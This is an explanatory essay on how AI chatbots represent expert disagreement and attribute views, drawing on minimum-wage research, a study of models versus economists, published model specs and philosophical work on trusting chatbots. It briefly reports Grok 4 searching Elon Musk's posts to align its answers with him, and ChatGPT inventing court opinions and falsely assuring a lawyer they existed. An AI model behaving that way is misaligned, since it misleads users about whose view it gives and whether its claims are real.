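# Representing experts who disagree in AI answers, and showing whose views they are

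## What is lost when an AI system answers a disputed question in one voice

Chatbots and AI search tools answer questions in fluent prose, usually in a single voice. This does no harm on settled matters, such as the boiling point of water at sea level. But when experts disagree, the reader gets a claim without learning whose it is. This can affect many readers, since almost a billion people use these systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Representing expert disagreement well means showing the reader that a dispute exists, what it is about and who holds each position. A chatbot's answer may have neither the footnotes that scholars use for this nor the sourcing rules that journalists follow.

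Here, a view is a claim or judgement on a disputed question, together with how confidently someone holds it. The holder is the person or body that actually holds the view. An attribution is a statement in the answer that a particular holder has a particular view.

### Three replies to one question

Economists have argued for generations about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, and it replies, "Yes. Raising the minimum wage reduces employment, especially in restaurants." *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) draws that conclusion from American data. The chatbot could just as fluently have replied that minimum wages have little or no effect on jobs, which is close to the position of *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024).

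One advantage of an answer in one voice is that it makes a definite claim, which a reader who knows the literature can check against the evidence and find lacking. Other readers can only ask again or look elsewhere, and they have no particular reason to, since nothing in the wording indicates that experts disagree.

"Economists disagree about this" is true but not much help, because it doesn't tell the reader what they disagree about. They might disagree about the direction of the effect, its size, the right way to measure it, or how to weigh lost jobs against better pay. The phrase also leaves out how much the two camps share. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez accept the modern statistical design that Dube and Lindner recommend and apply it to the same data sources and years, but they get a different answer.

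A fuller reply would name people and give their reasons. It might report that David Neumark and Antonio Rodriguez-Lopez, of the University of California, Irvine, argue that higher minimum wages reduce employment, while Arindrajit Dube, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Attila Lindner, of University College London, argue that the effects are very modest and sometimes positive. Then it would explain why economists could expect either result. Dube and Lindner set out how a wage floor above the market rate cuts jobs in a competitive labour market. Employers replace some workers with machinery, and they also raise prices, sell less and need fewer staff. But some employers have the power to set wages below the level competition would force them to pay. A wage floor can raise pay at these employers without the same loss of jobs.

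Theory doesn't settle whether minimum wages reduce employment, so the argument is about data, and it depends on measurement choices that look minor. In earlier work with two colleagues, Dube and Lindner measured employment as a share of population. Suppose a state has 1,000 people and 600 jobs. A few years after the minimum wage rises, it has 985 people and 594 jobs. Jobs have fallen by 1 per cent, but the share of people in work has risen from 60 to 60.3 per cent. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that the population measure hides job losses in this way. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) gives the case for the measure in lay terms: people also leave a state for reasons unrelated to wages, and nobody should blame the minimum wage for jobs that went with them.

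A reader of that reply can look up the papers, check whether these economists argue what the reply attributes to them, and judge their reasons. But two names on each side look like an even split, and the reply does not show how many economists agree with either pair. Finding that out would take something like a poll of a standing panel of economists. The reply also does not show why the system picked these four.

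### How a view gets into an answer

Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that the chat box alone does not explain how AI systems produce their answers. There are several layers behind the chat box, and any of them can introduce a view into the answer.

An AI system that answers questions is built on a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text. The model produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. If the training text contains decades of argument about the minimum wage, the model learns how those arguments go, but it doesn't reliably learn who made each one.

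Post-training is the later training that turns this raw model into an assistant with a settled manner and policies. In one common method, which Türkoğlu describes, people rank alternative answers and developers train the model towards the kind they preferred. If the rankers like short, confident replies to economic questions, the assistant will tend to give them, whether or not economists agree.

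The public uses products that contain more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

One influence on an answer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company running a chatbot places ahead of the user's question, usually out of the user's sight. A firm might tell its assistant to keep every answer under fifty words, or to take no side on political matters, and either instruction would change a reply about the minimum wage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company assigns each instruction a level of authority, and that neither developers nor users can override its hard rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect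 them, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. So at least three parties may have shaped the tone of an answer, apart from any economists whose views it draws on.

The other addition is retrieval, which means searching for documents and giving them to the model to answer from. Different documents can produce a different answer from the same model.

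A system with retrieval often cites or links to a document for a statement, and readers can easily make too much of these citations. A working link shows only that the document exists. Readers have to open it to learn whether it supports the statement, and even then they may be unable to tell whether the model drew the statement from that document or produced it from training and attached a plausible link.

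### Four questions inside "whose view is this?"

A reader who asks whose view an answer gives may want to know who holds the view, which document records it, what led the model to produce it (training, instructions or a search), or who vouches for it. Provenance covers the first three. Who vouches for the view is a separate question, and often the one the reader cares about.

It can be hard to tell whose view a page expresses, even when the page is short. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* refers to a review "that I co-authored with Arindrajit Dube". If a search tool keeps the text but drops the byline, it no longer has a name for the "I". The source note under the chart credits Dube and Ben Zipperer, so the writer is almost certainly Zipperer, but the system has to infer this or credit the institute. Estimates can be misattributed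 too. The City Journal newsletter puts the job losses in Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's paper at around 1 per cent on average, which its writer calls "my eyeball generalization of their tables". A chatbot could cite the newsletter and still wrongly credit the figure to the two economists.

A search may turn up a document several steps removed from the one that records a view. In a dispute over California's minimum wage for fast-food workers, a writer for The Sling traced a tweet by the economist Alex Tabarrok to a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, which cited two working papers with Jeffrey Clemens as lead author. One of those papers is the source of the estimate that fast-food employment fell by 2.7 per cent. A citation to the tweet would be accurate but would leave readers two steps away from that paper.

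What led the model to produce a sentence is the hardest of the four for an outsider to establish. Some evidence is public, such as the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. But system prompts are often private, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers disclose little about their training data, and do so inconsistently. Asking the chatbot why it gave an answer only produces more generated text, which may or may not describe what happened.

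Publishers often decline to vouch for the views they publish. RFBerlin, a research institute, issued Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's paper with a notice that the opinions in it belong to the authors, that the institute takes no policy positions, and that papers in the series are often preliminary. It had issued Dube and Lindner's paper in the same series two years earlier. A chatbot that introduced each paper's finding with "according to RFBerlin" would make the institute seem to contradict itself, though it had asserted neither finding.

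An imagined exchange shows how all four differ. Suppose a chatbot has web search and a system prompt that requires one-sentence answers with a link. It answers the minimum-wage question by saying that most American research finds that a rise lowers employment, especially among younger and less-educated workers, and it links to a university website. The linked page, UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026), is real. It reprints a passage from a Financial Times newsletter summarising Neumark and Peter Shirley's review of the research.

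Neumark and Shirley hold the view, as does the newsletter's writer, who passes it on as fact. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021) is the review that records the view and its evidence, but the link leads to an excerpt from somebody else's summary. The model produced the sentence because of a search result and an instruction to be brief. Had the search turned up the Economic Policy Institute post, the same model under the same instructions could have told the reader that most studies find little or no job loss. The linked page only reports that a newsletter featured a professor's research, though its web address suggests that the University of California stands behind the claim. The newsletter's writer comes closest to vouching for it, by describing the studies under review as "the reputable literature".

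### False consensus and false balance

That one-sentence reply is a case of false consensus, which is presenting one view as agreed when experts are divided. It treats one review's reading of the research as the state of the field. The opposite reply, based on the Economic Policy Institute's post, would have made the same mistake. Neumark and Shirley themselves begin from "the absence of agreement on what the research literature says", which they find more puzzling than the well-known disagreement among individual studies. A system can therefore mislead even when it accurately reports an expert summary it has retrieved.

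The opposite error is false balance, which means presenting views as equally supported when expert opinion or evidence strongly favours one. A familiar example is a broadcast debate that gives equal time to a climate scientist and someone who denies human-caused warming. A chatbot makes the same error when it answers a question about the cause of recent warming with "some scientists believe" and "others argue".

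Because the two errors are opposites, a blunt rule against one tends to produce the other. An assistant told always to give both sides will find a second side for questions that barely have one, and an assistant told to give the mainstream answer will invent one where none exists. Whether a reply makes either error depends on the evidence and the state of expert opinion, so it can't be judged from the wording alone. For example, "experts disagree" is fair on the minimum wage but misleading on the cause of global warming.

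Even an answer that pairs two views fairly can misstate what they disagree about. The two summaries of the minimum-wage research differ partly because of how studies are classified. In one, most studies find that employment falls, while in the other, most find little or no job loss. The Economic Policy Institute post grades studies by the percentage change in employment for a given percentage change in average pay, and it classes results between zero and −0.4 as "small negative", which counts towards "little or no job loss". If a study finds −0.2, a minimum-wage rise that lifts the average pay of the workers concerned by 10 per cent eliminates 2 per cent of their jobs. One reviewer can correctly count that study as evidence that minimum wages reduce employment, and another can correctly count it as evidence that the losses are small. The remaining disagreement is over methods and over whether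 the losses are small, which an answer that only contrasts the two headline findings doesn't show.

Anyone building a better answer, or judging one, can start by finding out whose view the system gives when nobody asks it to name a source. The second step is to establish whether experts disagree, and about what. The third is to choose between a single answer, a pooled estimate, which combines several experts' probabilities into one by a formula, and a range of views. The fourth is to trace each view to its holder and report it accurately, keeping in mind that an expert's name can itself influence readers and models. The fifth is to decide whether to use simulated experts, which are language models told to answer as a given expert or kind of expert, and whether a system should ever speak in the name of a real person. The last step is to check the finished answer against the experts' views.

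## Whose view an unattributed answer expresses

Some researchers describe a language model as a simulator with no view of its own. Even if they are right, its answers can resemble one group of experts more than another, and a reader who sees no attribution will not notice. An outsider can test for this by asking a model questions that experts have already answered and comparing the replies. Explaining the resemblance is harder because it requires examining each place where a view can enter: the training text, post-training, the company's written policy, the instructions of the operator (the firm that runs the chatbot) and the pages a search returns.

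### Fifteen models and 179 economists

The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets in Chicago has polled leading academic economists since 2011. Each economist responds to a proposition on a scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree" and rates their own confidence. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 885 of these propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and compared the models' replies with 45,983 responses from 179 economists.

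Every model received the same prompt, with instructions to answer as an expert academic economist, pick one of five answers, explain the choice in a sentence or two and state its confidence from 1 to 10. The study therefore measures which economists a model resembles when someone asks it to answer as one and doesn't let it reply "it depends". These answers are not quite what a member of the public sees.

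The benchmark for each proposition was the economists' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose that answer 64.6 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 63.6 per cent and Grok 4.1, the lowest, 45.2 per cent. The economists picked their panel's most common answer 52.4 per cent of the time, so 13 of the 15 models chose it more often than a typical panel member did. If answers one step away also count, the models' rates range from 78.0 to 96.6 per cent. Gürdal and Torul call the match rate "accuracy", but they warn that on a divided question it only measures agreement with the largest group, which may be 40 per cent of the panel and may be wrong.

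The models' answers differed from the economists' more in strength than in direction. The published figures for economists include the 17.9 per cent of cases in which a panel member abstained or had no opinion, an option the models did not have. The middle column below excludes those cases.

| Answer | Economists, as published (%) | Economists, abstentions removed (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
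| Strongly Agree | 13.1 | 16.0 | 0.1 |
| Agree | 33.3 | 40.6 | 59.9 |
| Uncertain | 21.0 | 25.6 | 12.5 |
| Disagree | 11.6 | 14.1 | 24.8 |
| Strongly Disagree | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

The economists agreed or strongly agreed about 57 per cent of the time and the models about 60 per cent, but the models almost never agreed strongly. The models also answered "Uncertain" half as often as the economists, though the rate varied widely between companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 32.9 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 chose it 0.7 per cent of the time. Despite rarely agreeing strongly, the models reported more confidence than the economists, averaging 7.47 out of 10 against 5.78.

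Gürdal and Torul compared each model's answer with each panel member's answer to the same proposition to see which economists the models resembled. Thirteen of the 15 models matched Nobel laureates significantly more often than other economists, and the coefficients across the panel ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. All 15 matched the American panel better than the European one.

The study also sorts economists by institution. "Freshwater" economists, here those at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, have a reputation for trusting markets, while "saltwater" economists, at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, see more room for government. Thirteen models matched freshwater economists significantly more often than they matched economists from elsewhere. But four of the five flagship models also matched saltwater economists more often than the rest, which weakens the evidence for a market-oriented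 lean. The freshwater advantage was larger than the saltwater advantage in 10 of the 15 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the freshwater advantage was 3.8 points and the saltwater advantage 1.9, while for GPT-5.2 the two were nearly equal. Tilts of this size show up over hundreds of propositions, and a reader cannot use them to tell whose view a particular answer gives.

The models' written explanations seem to lean the other way. Gürdal and Torul converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with five sample justifications, one for each possible answer. They gave answer k the weight exp(s_k/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T), where s_k is the explanation's similarity to the sample for that answer and T is 0.01. By this measure, strong agreement was far more common in the explanations, at 22.3 per cent, than in the votes. On 346 propositions that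 divide market-oriented from interventionist economists, 14 of the 15 models were closer to a simulated Daron Acemoglu, of MIT, than to a simulated John Cochrane, of Hoover.

Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning shows more conviction than their votes do. The votes are safer evidence, because an imprecise measure of the reasoning could produce the same gap. With T at 0.01, an explanation that scores 0.62 against the "Agree" sample and 0.60 against "Strongly Agree" gives the first more than seven times the weight of the second, so tiny differences in wording can greatly change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, also wrote the sample justifications and played the two economists.

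Models matched the panel less well where economists disagreed. For each one-step increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, the models' answers lay about 0.43 of a step further from the most common answer. About 74 per cent of the models' apparent decline on recent propositions disappears once the analysis accounts for division and uncertainty among the economists.

The match is weaker partly because a split panel's most common answer has fewer supporters, so anyone would miss it more often. The models' confidence is harder to justify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its stated confidence on divisive propositions, but Grok 4.1 barely did, and its confidence averaged 8.4 out of 10 even though it matched the economists least. A high confidence score on a divisive proposition gives readers the false impression that experts agree.

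Some of these findings might change under other conditions. Gürdal and Torul used one prompt, so they could not tell how much different wording would change the answers. They also left the models' optional reasoning modes off, although two DeepSeek models reason by default, and set the models to give their most likely answer every time. Companies also replace models quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, four months after the study appeared.

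### What training text can and cannot explain

Gürdal and Torul suggest that models favour Nobel laureates because the training text gives extra weight to famous economists. This is plausible, but they had no access to the training text, and outsiders cannot examine it for most commercial models.

A model's training text ends at a cutoff date. If its answers depend on that text having covered a question, they should get worse for questions published after the cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 of a step just past its cutoff. Claude 3 Haiku showed no detectable jump, though that does not prove there was none. The center publishes its poll results online, so a model could match the economists on older propositions partly because their votes were in its training text.

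A few developers publish their training text. One is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute that releases the full training text of its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues described in 2025, finds the stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the training text, keeps the longest and most distinctive, and displays documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in seconds.

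Suppose an OLMo model writes that "higher minimum wages reduce teenage employment", and the tool finds the phrase in 40 documents. Some assert the claim, but others may quote it to rebut it or set it as an essay question. The model might have written the same sentence without any of the 40, because it could have learned the point from thousands of passages that word it differently, which a word-for-word search cannot find. Liu and colleagues caution that the matches are neither causes of the answer nor evidence for it.

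Influence functions are an attempt to get at causes. They estimate how much more or less probable an answer would have become if one training passage had counted slightly more. For a passage z and an answer a, the estimate is

∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z).

Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that text more probable. If the gradients for the passage and the answer point the same way, the influence is positive. The middle term, H⁻¹, corrects for how sharply the model's fit to the rest of the training text worsens as the parameters move in each direction. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model.

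In 2023, Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, approximated how much individual training passages influenced the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence on a typical answer was spread over a great many passages. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the answer's theme more than its wording.

Chang and colleagues, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), compared the two approaches by looking for the sources of an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers in a training text of 160 billion tokens. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. A method based on influence was better at finding passages that made the answer more probable when the model trained on them for one more step. The passage that states a fact is often not the one the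 model learned it from.

Those experiments traced facts. Opinions should be harder to trace, because a claim like "the job losses are small" sums up a body of research and need not come from any single passage. Post-training can also override whatever view the training text favoured. A matching passage shows only that the model could have been exposed to the view during training, which was already clear for a dispute as old as the one over the minimum wage.

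### What post-training leaves behind

Companies seldom publish the comparisons and ratings they use in post-training, so outsiders mostly see the results. Gürdal and Torul think models almost never choose "Strongly Agree" most likely because post-training rewards a neutral manner. The table above doesn't fit this explanation well. The models chose "Strongly Disagree" nearly as often as the economists did, and a general habit of neutrality should have made both extreme answers less common.

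Changes between releases are more informative. Grok 4 matched the economists' most common answer 59.0 per cent of the time, but its successor, Grok 4.1, did so only 45.2 per cent of the time. Gürdal and Torul attribute the drop to changes in how xAI aligned the new release. A user who asked both versions about the same tariff might have received different economic answers from what looked like the same product, with no new research in between.

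The cleanest test would compare a model before and after post-training. This is possible for some open models, whose developers release both versions, but for most commercial chatbots the public gets only the finished assistant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long description of how they are training their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic's is the constitution it released in January 2026 for its Claude models.

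Two of the five values underlying the October revision of the Model Spec bear on disputed questions. Newsroom America summarises the first, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and the second, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The more specific rules, which date from 2025, include taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In a post on an earlier version, OpenAI said it wanted its models to avoid steering users with an agenda.

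Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the October changes and judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and the 2025 versions placed both of these rules at that level. Someone who asks for only the case against minimum wages can get it.

Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of a dispute. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies only to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Operators can adjust these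 defaults.

The two policies would produce similar answers to many questions. Mowshowitz sees the main difference as one of form, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. For a reader who wants to know whose view an answer gives, how each policy treats the model's own opinions matters more. Anthropic allows Claude, when asked for its opinion, to acknowledge having one but decline to share it. OpenAI considers it a fault if ChatGPT appears to have a personal political opinion. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article about the company's October 2025 research on political bias, lists this among the behaviours the company tests for, along with amplifying a user's emotional political language and covering a contested topic from one side.

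The same article points out that OpenAI never defines "bias". OpenAI's tests concern how ChatGPT behaves, and a model could pass all of them while misreporting where experts stand. For example, an answer on the minimum wage could be calm, impersonal and two-sided but omit that experts disagree partly about the size of the effect.

Written rules also leave a lot to interpretation. In August 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of its Model Spec with the preferences of members of the public. OpenAI acknowledged that people could read its rule on the spectrum of opinion in many ways, and rank the same answers differently as a result. A model applying the Spec agreed with the public about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

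Written policy is the influence on an answer that outsiders can inspect most easily. OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec and keeps a public log of changes, but the log doesn't record whether models comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The text also changes often. OpenAI revised it on 18 August 2026, about ten weeks before the October version, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Anyone who cites the policy to explain an answer therefore needs the version in force when the answer was given, and even that version shows only what OpenAI intended.

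### Operators, users and the Grok case

An operator can change the default without telling the reader. In its account of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left this group of commitments unchanged. The promise doesn't extend to other firms that build chatbots on OpenAI's models. A trade association could run such a chatbot with instructions to stress the costs of minimum wages, and users would see only the replies.

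An unattributed answer may even express the reader's own view. Chatbots increasingly draw on earlier conversations, and a model that has inferred a user's politics might adjust its answers to match. According to KIberblick, the October Spec tells models not to use such context merely because it is available, and to answer questions about how they used it fully and accurately. Users can therefore ask, but the reply is also generated text and may be wrong. A better check is to compare the answer with one from a new session with memory switched off.

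Retrieval is easier to observe when a product displays its searches, as Grok did in July 2025. The Associated Press reported that month that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The question did not mention Musk, but Grok searched the social network X for his posts on the subject before it answered.

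Willison obtained a copy of Grok's system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's position when someone asked for its own. A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation in a statement on X. According to the company, when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt, which it publishes, to tell Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

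The view in those answers was identifiably Musk's, and the posts that recorded it were public. Without the search log, though, a one-word answer would have passed for the model's own judgement. The log showed which documents the model fetched, but not how much they changed the answer. Measuring that would require running the same question many times with and without the search. The new instruction also doesn't prove that Musk's opinions have no influence on Grok, because it doesn't change whatever the model learned in training.

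### Magnus's case against trusting chatbots

Most readers will never inspect a search log, so they must decide whether to believe an answer from its text alone. The philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that they are badly equipped to do so. Magnus first considers ordinary testimony, such as a student mentioning that they are from Vermont. We assume that the student knows this and is sincere. A chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so neither assumption applies.

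Readers often have to judge claims by strangers online. They may consider whether the source has authority, but Magnus holds that a chatbot cannot have any, since it models how people talk and not the world they talk about. Readers may also consider whether someone writing about physics sounds like a physicist. This works with people because those who master the language of a field usually learn some of its substance too, but a language model can produce the style without the substance.

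Checking whether a claim is plausible still helps to rule out nonsense. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that without knowing any philosophy, because two of the three names don't match. Plausibility is a much weaker reason to accept a claim, because the chatbot does not mark which of its statements are guesses.

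A careful reader might test a chatbot on a familiar topic first, but a good answer there may be little evidence that it will answer well on an unfamiliar one. In Magnus's trials, ChatGPT gave a fairly good account of a well-known argument about inductive risk and then a terrible account of an obscure thesis related to it. The test is sensible with a human source, because it would be a coincidence if that person's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did.

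The remaining strategy is to ask several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and Gürdal and Torul's results support this. Pairs of their models gave the same answer 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for pairs of economists. On the most divisive third of the propositions, the figures were 61.0 and 31.2 per cent. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Someone who gets the same answer about a disputed policy from three chatbots has therefore learned much less than someone who gets it from three economists.

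Magnus doubts two remedies that engineers tend to propose, transparency and reliability. Companies keep many details private, and even a reader who knew everything about the algorithm and its training would not know how likely a given sentence is to be true. An overall error rate would not help much either, because performance varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing their products.

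The best reply is that most of this is right, but the reader doesn't have to trust the chatbot at all. If an answer attributes a claim to Dube and Lindner and links to their paper, the reader can ask the usual questions about them: who they are, whether other economists take them seriously, and whether the paper supports the claim. The chatbot then helps the reader find sources, as a librarian would. Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult other sources would bother with a chatbot. It can save time, because finding the right paper, and the right page in it, is often the slow part.

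Measurement also helps more than Magnus allows. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, which answered without documents. Gürdal and Torul show that researchers can measure how often a specific model's answers agree with the experts in a particular field, and where they stop agreeing. Magnus would point out that such results go out of date, but researchers can repeat the test on each new release.

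The reply depends on the attribution being accurate, and chatbots make mistakes even when citing pages they have retrieved. Magnus recalls two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for filing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When questioned, ChatGPT assured one of the lawyers that the opinions appeared in legal databases, which it could not consult. Looking up the citations would have exposed the invention. An answer that names neither a document nor anyone who holds the view gives the reader nothing to look up, and Magnus's argument largely holds against such answers.

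## Finding out whether experts disagree, and about what

Someone has to establish that experts disagree before an AI answer can include the names of people on each side. That might be a developer, an editor checking the output or a reader with doubts. The safest order is to settle the exact question, decide who counts as an expert on it, look for direct evidence of what those experts think, and use the general literature only if there is no such evidence. Search tools tend to start with the last step because they retrieve documents.

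### Settling the question and the experts

A small change in a question can turn near-agreement into a split. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that asked philosophers which groups of things have some conscious members. For current AI systems, 3.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards consciousness and 82.4 per cent rejected it. For future AI systems, 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards it and 26.8 per cent rejected it. A chatbot asked whether philosophers think AI is conscious could therefore report broad rejection or a split, depending on whether it used the figures for current or future systems. The survey closed in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so its figures for current AI systems don't cover the ones people use now.

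Before looking for disagreement about the minimum wage, someone also has to specify how large the rise is, where it applies, whose jobs it affects and over how many years.

Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, from its secondary questions, which concern the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. He prefers a strong sense of "expert", meaning someone with many true beliefs about both. Nobody can use that definition to pick experts in an unresolved dispute, since it would require knowing who is right. Goldman also allows a weak sense, which covers anyone who knows the evidence and the competing positions well. An expert in this weak sense is a good person to ask whether a field is divided.

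Survey designers avoid the problem by choosing people based on their posts or publications rather than their opinions. This kind of test can expose a false dispute. IAI's *Scientific consensus needs dissent* recounts Naomi Oreskes's finding that the people who publicly reject the climate change consensus have not contributed to the peer-reviewed climate science literature, though some may have doctorates and university posts in unrelated sciences.

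Too narrow a group has its own bias, because people may specialise in a subject out of prior commitment to one side. Where figures exist for both specialists and the wider field, an answer can give both. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 44.9 per cent of philosophers leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 48.7 per cent of specialists in normative ethics, so the choice of group made little difference to the result on that question.

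### What surveys, guidelines and reviews leave out

The best direct evidence of expert disagreement is a poll designed to measure it. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them (23 per cent) completed the survey. Each respondent got 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from 60 more specialised ones, and could then answer the rest. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, endorse several answers, write in their own, or say they did not know the issue well enough to answer.

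Those options matter because people forced to choose may report opinions they don't hold. Each specialised question reached about 1,100 people, but only about 560 gave an answer on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The counting method also affects the ranking of deontology, which bases ethics on duties, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Deontology leads by 32.1 to 30.6 per cent if every endorsement counts, but consequentialism leads by 21.4 to 19.7 per cent if only people who picked a single theory count. Virtue ethics is ahead of both either way. A chatbot that reported either ranking without explaining how the answers were counted would hide the fact that the order depends on the method.

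Three-quarters of the people invited to take Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers did not finish it. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about 1.5 times as common among respondents as in the profession. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers by specialism and gender, which changed few results by more than 3 percentage points, although it changed one by almost 10. They could not correct for differences they could not measure, or recover views they never asked about. They acknowledge that the survey is biased towards traditional questions in English-speaking analytic philosophy.

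In a standing poll, such as the panel of economists in the previous section, the same people answer new questions for years, which shows when they change their minds. The poll covers only its own members' views on the propositions its organisers choose. Most polls also record few reasons, so they can show that experts are split without showing why.

Professional guidelines and systematic reviews are easier to find than polls, and people often use them instead. A guideline gives a profession's official advice, which mixes evidence with judgements about cost and acceptable risk. The committee that writes it has to settle on a recommendation, so readers may never learn how many members objected. A systematic review combines or summarises the results of the studies that meet stated criteria, but researchers who distrust those studies may not believe its findings. A review's main conclusion also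 depends on how the reviewers sort the results, as the two summaries of minimum-wage research showed.

Reading the literature without any of these aids is the weakest method, because papers overrepresent people who publish a lot and positions that make an interesting paper. Researchers who think a question is settled also have little reason to write about it.

### How experts misjudge their own field

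One shortcut is to ask an insider what the field believes. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. They asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of contested statements, and then asked them to estimate what share of the field would agree. The analysis covers 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those eligible.

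Respondents made their largest error on scaling. They predicted on average that 47 per cent would agree that existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They also underestimated by 19 points how many colleagues thought most published research in the field was of dubious scientific value (67 per cent agreed). On other questions they were nearly right. They predicted that 49 per cent would say a model trained only on text could understand language, and 51 per cent did. The people who were "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error.

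The sample leaned towards Americans, academics and Twitter users, which could account for some of the gap on scaling. The survey took place in mid-2022, so the 17 per cent is not evidence of what researchers think now. Similar misjudgements occur in other fields. After 727 people tried to predict the results of a 2009 survey of philosophers, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) concluded in *What do philosophers believe?* that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about the spread of views in their own profession.

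Michael and colleagues point out that researchers learn about their field from colleagues, invited talks and social media, which amplify already prominent or controversial voices. A language model learns about the field partly from similar public talk, so it may well pick up the same errors. When an expert writes that "most of my colleagues accept this", an answer should attribute the estimate to that expert rather than repeat it as a fact about the field.

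### Five things experts can disagree about

Once there is good evidence that experts disagree, the AI needs to say what they disagree about. Many disputes mix definitions, evidence, method, forecasts and values, but usually one of these accounts for most of the disagreement.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined when they asked whether a language model could understand language, so some of the even split may be a disagreement about a word. We can check by replacing the word with what each side means by it. One camp might mean answering questions about a passage as well as a person can, and another might mean connecting words with things in the world. If both camps give the same answers to these two plainer questions, they were disagreeing about a **definition**. Agreement rose to 67 per cent for models that also learn from images and other data, which suggests that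 some respondents had the second meaning in mind. An answer should give both definitions and explain what follows from each.

Experts may also disagree because they have seen different **evidence**. Suppose one doctor thinks a patient has pneumonia and another, who has looked at this morning's scan, does not. If the dispute would end once they shared everything they had, it is about evidence. An AI should say what each side is relying on. If one side has missed something, the AI should say that too, because presenting the two doctors as equals would be false balance.

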